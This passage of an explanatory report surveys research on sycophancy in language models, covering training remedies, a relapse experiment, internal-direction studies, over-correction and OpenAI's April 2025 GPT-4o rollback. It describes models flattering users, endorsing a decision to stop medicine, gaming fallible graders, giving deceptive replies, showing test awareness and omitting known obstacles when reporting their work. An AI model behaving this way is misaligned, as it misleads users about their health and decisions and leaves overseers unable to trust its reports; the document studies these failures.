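Three of the five models therefore showed no clear improvement on single questions. Qwen3 had little room to improve on the ordinary prompt, since it started at 10%. Some of the gains in the middle column also reflect better formatting. Before training, Phi-3 gave a usable pair of answers to only 76 of the 100 questions.

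Wei and colleagues' older remedy did slightly better on SmolLM3. Applied to the same 800 questions, it cut the share of altered answers to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points, using about one eightieth of the compute, though it required the correct answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness left 5% of answers altered. Each method had a single training run, so differences of a few questions are not enough to rank them. But three quite different methods nearly removed the habit from a small model, so it is shallow in the second sense, at least on test questions that closely resemble the training data.

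It is less certain why the truth serum worked. When Mytsyk and colleagues kept only the second term, which does not depend on a reply's own answer, altered answers still fell by almost 14 points, a drop their theory does not explain.

### A habit that came back in five steps

A model can pass a test for sycophancy and still be easy to make sycophantic again. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, an unreviewed blog post by an independent researcher, describes a small experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researcher first made the model sycophantic through SFT on 3,236 flattering answers, then used DPO to reverse the change by training it to prefer honest answers over sycophantic ones.

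| Measure | Original | After sycophantic SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy score | 0.256 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Correct answers dropped after a challenge | 26% | 60% | 26% |
| Sycophancy when judging arguments | 3% | 39% | 4% |

The third row is surprising because the SFT data contained only factual questions. Flattery had spread from factual questions to judging arguments, and DPO reversed that too. DPO did not fully reverse the flattery on factual questions, many of which came with pressure towards a wrong answer. The score for these questions stayed at 0.447, compared with 0.393 originally.

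The researcher then trained the original and repaired models on the sycophantic examples again. Within 5 steps, the repaired model was more sycophantic than the original model was after 50. The researcher concluded that DPO had suppressed the behaviour but left its internal basis in place.

Familiarity with the examples is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. The repaired model had already trained on them for 147 steps, while the original had never seen them. Relearning familiar material is usually faster, whether or not a general tendency to flatter has survived. Training both models on new sycophantic examples about a different subject would have separated the two explanations.

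The post's other evidence is a probe trained to predict sycophantic answers from the sycophantic model's internal activity. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.815 on that model, 0.677 on the repaired model and 0.611 on the original. The repaired model resembles the sycophantic one slightly more than the original does. But the probe did almost as well on the original, which predates the SFT, so most of its success on the repaired model can be explained without any remaining effect of the SFT. The researcher also acknowledges that a probe can find a pattern the model no longer uses.

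The quick relapse matters to developers even if its cause is mundane, because a company that fine-tunes a repaired model on gushing customer-service transcripts might undo the repair without noticing. We don't know whether sycophancy that arose in ordinary training would return as quickly, because this sycophancy was implanted on purpose, with a few thousand examples, shortly before it was removed.

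### Separate directions for agreement and praise

A remedy might also fail because it targets the wrong behaviour. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism, and that remedies for one do not carry over to another.

In the preprint *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation inside the models. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise. They then computed a separate internal direction for each behaviour, much as Yang and colleagues did for agreement in general.

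In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreement with a correct claim and agreement with a false one had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. Praise had a different direction from both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement during generation made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed its praise or its agreement with correct claims. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

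This supports the idea that models retain their knowledge even when they are sycophantic, since the model processes "yes, 18 − 12 is 5" differently from "yes, 18 − 12 is 6" even though both agree with the user. But the first reply is also false and the second is true, so the direction for false agreement might just be a direction for false statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty.

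The peer-reviewed paper *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi et al., 2026) gives some reason to think that a model's truthfulness and its resistance to pressure are distinct. Genadi et al. compared a direction in the model's activations for resisting deference with "truthful" directions from earlier research and found limited overlap. The attention heads that most influenced sycophancy attended disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. Strengthening a model's resistance to pressure may therefore do little to improve its accuracy.

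### A model that never gives way

The opposite failure is over-correction, in which a model learns to reject both true and false claims from users. Suppose a model first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Users then dispute 10 of its right answers and correct 20 of its wrong ones. The invented figures below compare three ways the model could respond.

| Response to users | Right answers dropped | Valid corrections accepted | Right at the end |
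|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way 60% of the time | 6 | 12 | 76 |
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Usually tells good objections from bad | 1 | 12 | 81 |

A test in which users dispute only correct answers would rank the second model best, although that model ends up with the fewest right answers. How much accuracy a model loses by refusing to change its answers depends on how often users are right, and in most sycophancy tests users are always wrong.

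Wei and colleagues' test has this gap because every sum in it was wrong, so a model that disagreed with everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers wanted to include correct sums, but the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise them even when no user opinion was given. The training data did contain true claims, which makes blanket disagreement less likely, but the researchers could not rule it out.

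Mytsyk and colleagues saw a related failure directly. Late in training, Phi-3's measured sycophancy dropped to zero because the model had begun to give the same answer to every question, with or without the user's opinion. On a balanced set of true and false statements, that answer is right about half the time. The researchers replaced the model by hand with an earlier checkpoint. SmolLM3 collapsed in the same way when they rewarded only surprisingly common answers and left out the term for predictions. With the prompt that asked for a prediction, its sycophancy score improved by 24 points, but its accuracy under pressure fell by 25. Blank and colleagues' label swap similarly produced a model that ignored nearly every bare objection but had become much less accurate.

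Mytsyk and colleagues describe SycEval as a benchmark that separately counts cases where a model gives way and ends up with a right answer and cases where it ends up with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues disputed only answers that were correct to begin with, so a checkpoint with a lower SycEval score in their comparison may be better at judging objections or merely harder to persuade. Measuring both kinds of change would expose models that are merely harder to persuade.

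## What deployed chatbots show

The companies that run the most widely used chatbots hold most of the evidence about them and choose what to measure and publish. Outsiders learn about the rewards used in training mainly when something has gone wrong. In the best-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

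OpenAI explained the episode twice, first in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from user feedback and internal data that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

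According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* That user had asked for the affirmations outright, so the reply was as much obedience as flattery. These anecdotes don't show how common such replies were.

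OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards, which cover whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

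Changing the mix of rewards can greatly change how often a model flatters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flattering answer lowers the main reward by 0.5 points and raises the thumbs reward by 1 point. With 90% of the weight on the main reward and 10% on the thumbs reward, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.35 points. With a 60/40 split, it raises the combined reward by 0.10 points. If the model flatters in 20% of its answers before training and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective reduces that rate to below 1% under the first mix and increases it to about 40% under the second, even though each reward scores flattery the same way in both cases.

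### The checks that passed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

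OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few testers. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison, who discussed the second account on his weblog, thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

The A/B tests were also a weak check because they used some of the same user feedback as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the chatbot. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse.

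### What the episode supports

OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT with a new mix of rewards, and ordinary users noticed a change in its behaviour within days. OpenAI said the version it then restored was more balanced, so the update as a whole very probably caused the change. This evidence is useful because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, while most experiments on sycophancy involve models that few people ever talk to.

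The evidence that the thumbs reward in particular caused the shift towards sycophancy is much weaker, because OpenAI released several changes together and published no comparison with a model that had all the changes except that reward. OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

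Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also an unusual kind of preference data. Hired reviewers usually follow instructions to compare two answers to someone else's question, whereas ChatGPT users rate one answer to their own question, and only when they choose to. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic rewards. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it. The episode is also weak evidence that training on ratings inevitably makes models sycophantic, because the version OpenAI restored had been through reinforcement learning too, with a main reward that apparently discouraged flattery.

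### OpenAI's later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report for its next main model, included sycophancy scores. The offline test uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

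These are large drops, but OpenAI measured them itself. It had also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by grading replies to realistic conversations and using the grade as a reward. If the test used a similar grader, GPT-5 had in effect been trained for the test. The traffic figures are less open to this objection because the prompts came from actual users, but they are preliminary and give only relative changes. A 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

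*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that forcing flattery to be subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against visible flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't recognise, which would be more dangerous. The published scores can't rule this out, because a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it both when rewarding the model and when testing it.

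Still, the scores suggest that preference training doesn't make sycophancy inevitable. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4o, yet it probably also learned partly from preferences, since OpenAI had listed users' liking for an answer among its rewards three months earlier. But the improvement came with a direct penalty for sycophancy, which a developer needs only if the model would otherwise be too agreeable. That excess agreeableness could come from the preference rewards, from the base model or from supervised fine-tuning, for which OpenAI uses example answers written by people or by existing models. Separating these causes would take scores from each training stage and from a copy trained without the penalty.

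### Confidence and length in newer models

The GPT-5 system card shows how often models guess, though it doesn't directly measure whether their wording matches their accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small reasoning model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time without web access. Its successor was right almost as often, at 22%, but wrong only 26% of the time, apparently because it declined to answer about half the questions instead of guessing. The full-sized reasoning model improved less, with wrong answers falling from 46% to 40%.

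OpenAI had rewarded the full-sized GPT-5 model for admitting when it could not do a task. When testers asked about images they had removed from the prompt, OpenAI classed 9% of GPT-5's replies as deceptive, compared with 87% of replies from the older model, o3. OpenAI writes in the system card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because doing so successfully earns a high reward.

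Later results are mixed. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and had a monitoring model flag bad behaviour. Astra received fewer flags for concealing uncertainty than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning more often showed awareness of being tested (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. By November, OpenAI had reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

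OpenAI now adjusts scores on its own health tests for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking scheme. On HealthBench, its main set of health questions, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and gains 2.99 for every 500 under.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Uncorrected score | Score corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
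| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The correction moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last. A developer who used the uncorrected score would have preferred GPT-5.5, the wordiest of the three. How much to deduct per 500 characters is a judgment, but on a companion test for clinicians, Astra beat GPT-5.5 even without the correction (68.2 to 57.2) while writing about 17% less. So answers from successive OpenAI models have become shorter on these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training inevitably produces over-explanation.

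Shorter and less flattering answers are not necessarily more accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, to give briefer replies with less flattery. Infobae reports that average length in the health tests fell by about 12%, but the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer errors than the August model. Its HealthBench score, corrected for length, dropped from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI gave no comparative figures for flattery, so nobody outside the company can say how much it fell. The cause of the extra errors is also unknown.

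### Other developers and an independent test

Anthropic includes sycophancy in the alignment assessments it publishes with its models. In April 2026 it claimed that Claude Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than its earlier models and its rivals' models, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, but with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault of discouraging people too readily. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own products, and the 92% honesty rate does not measure sycophancy, since a model can be truthful about facts and still overpraise a poem.

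Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated how original small variations on existing work were in an exercise with teams of biology experts, and called the model poorly calibrated about novelty, as thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The overestimates could come from a tendency to please users learned in training or from bad judgment, and the exercise was not designed to tell these apart.

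Google has published less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes tests but gives few of the results, and criticizes Anthropic more mildly for the same thing. The three companies' claims can't be compared because there is no shared test.

The broadest independent comparison suggests the opposite of what the developers claim. Two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited behaviours of language models, described in papers between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky (Губайловский) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) that nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished from the newer models, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency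 to agree with the user. The habit of reasoning at length about simple sums, which is related to over-explanation, disappeared within about six weeks.

The Stanford result and OpenAI's scores can both be right. GPT-5 may be less sycophantic than GPT-4o even if the 20 models as a group have become more so, and a developer that trains against its own definition of sycophancy will do best on tests that share that definition. The increase is more striking because the prompts were reused from published work. Developers could have trained on them, and in many other cases models no longer fail on old prompts. But the press report doesn't give the size of the increase, and a trend across finished products can't show which stage of training caused it.

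### Whether flattery pays

Companies have a reason to tolerate agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, and OpenAI released the April update because trial users liked it. When companies consider usage in deciding whether to launch a model, a more agreeable model has an advantage, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

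The same episode drew complaints from users within days. One wrote on OpenAI's own forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. OpenAI had to withdraw a product, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted the problem. That summer, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discussed the episode alongside a New York Times article about people whom chatbot answers had sent "spiraling". Both OpenAI and Anthropic now advertise reduced sycophancy when they release models, so they probably don't think customers want more of it.

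OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as Liang and colleagues trained their shopping adviser on later ratings. That would help less with quarrels than with purchases, because a user may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot persuades them that they were in the right. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot, a problem more directly tied to repeat use. OpenAI's own language models were the main graders.

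User complaints probably curb blatant flattery more than agreement with false beliefs. Users can see that "you are divine" is absurd, and screenshots of it spread quickly. But when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, the answer looks correct to the user, who has no reason to complain and may well click the thumbs-up.
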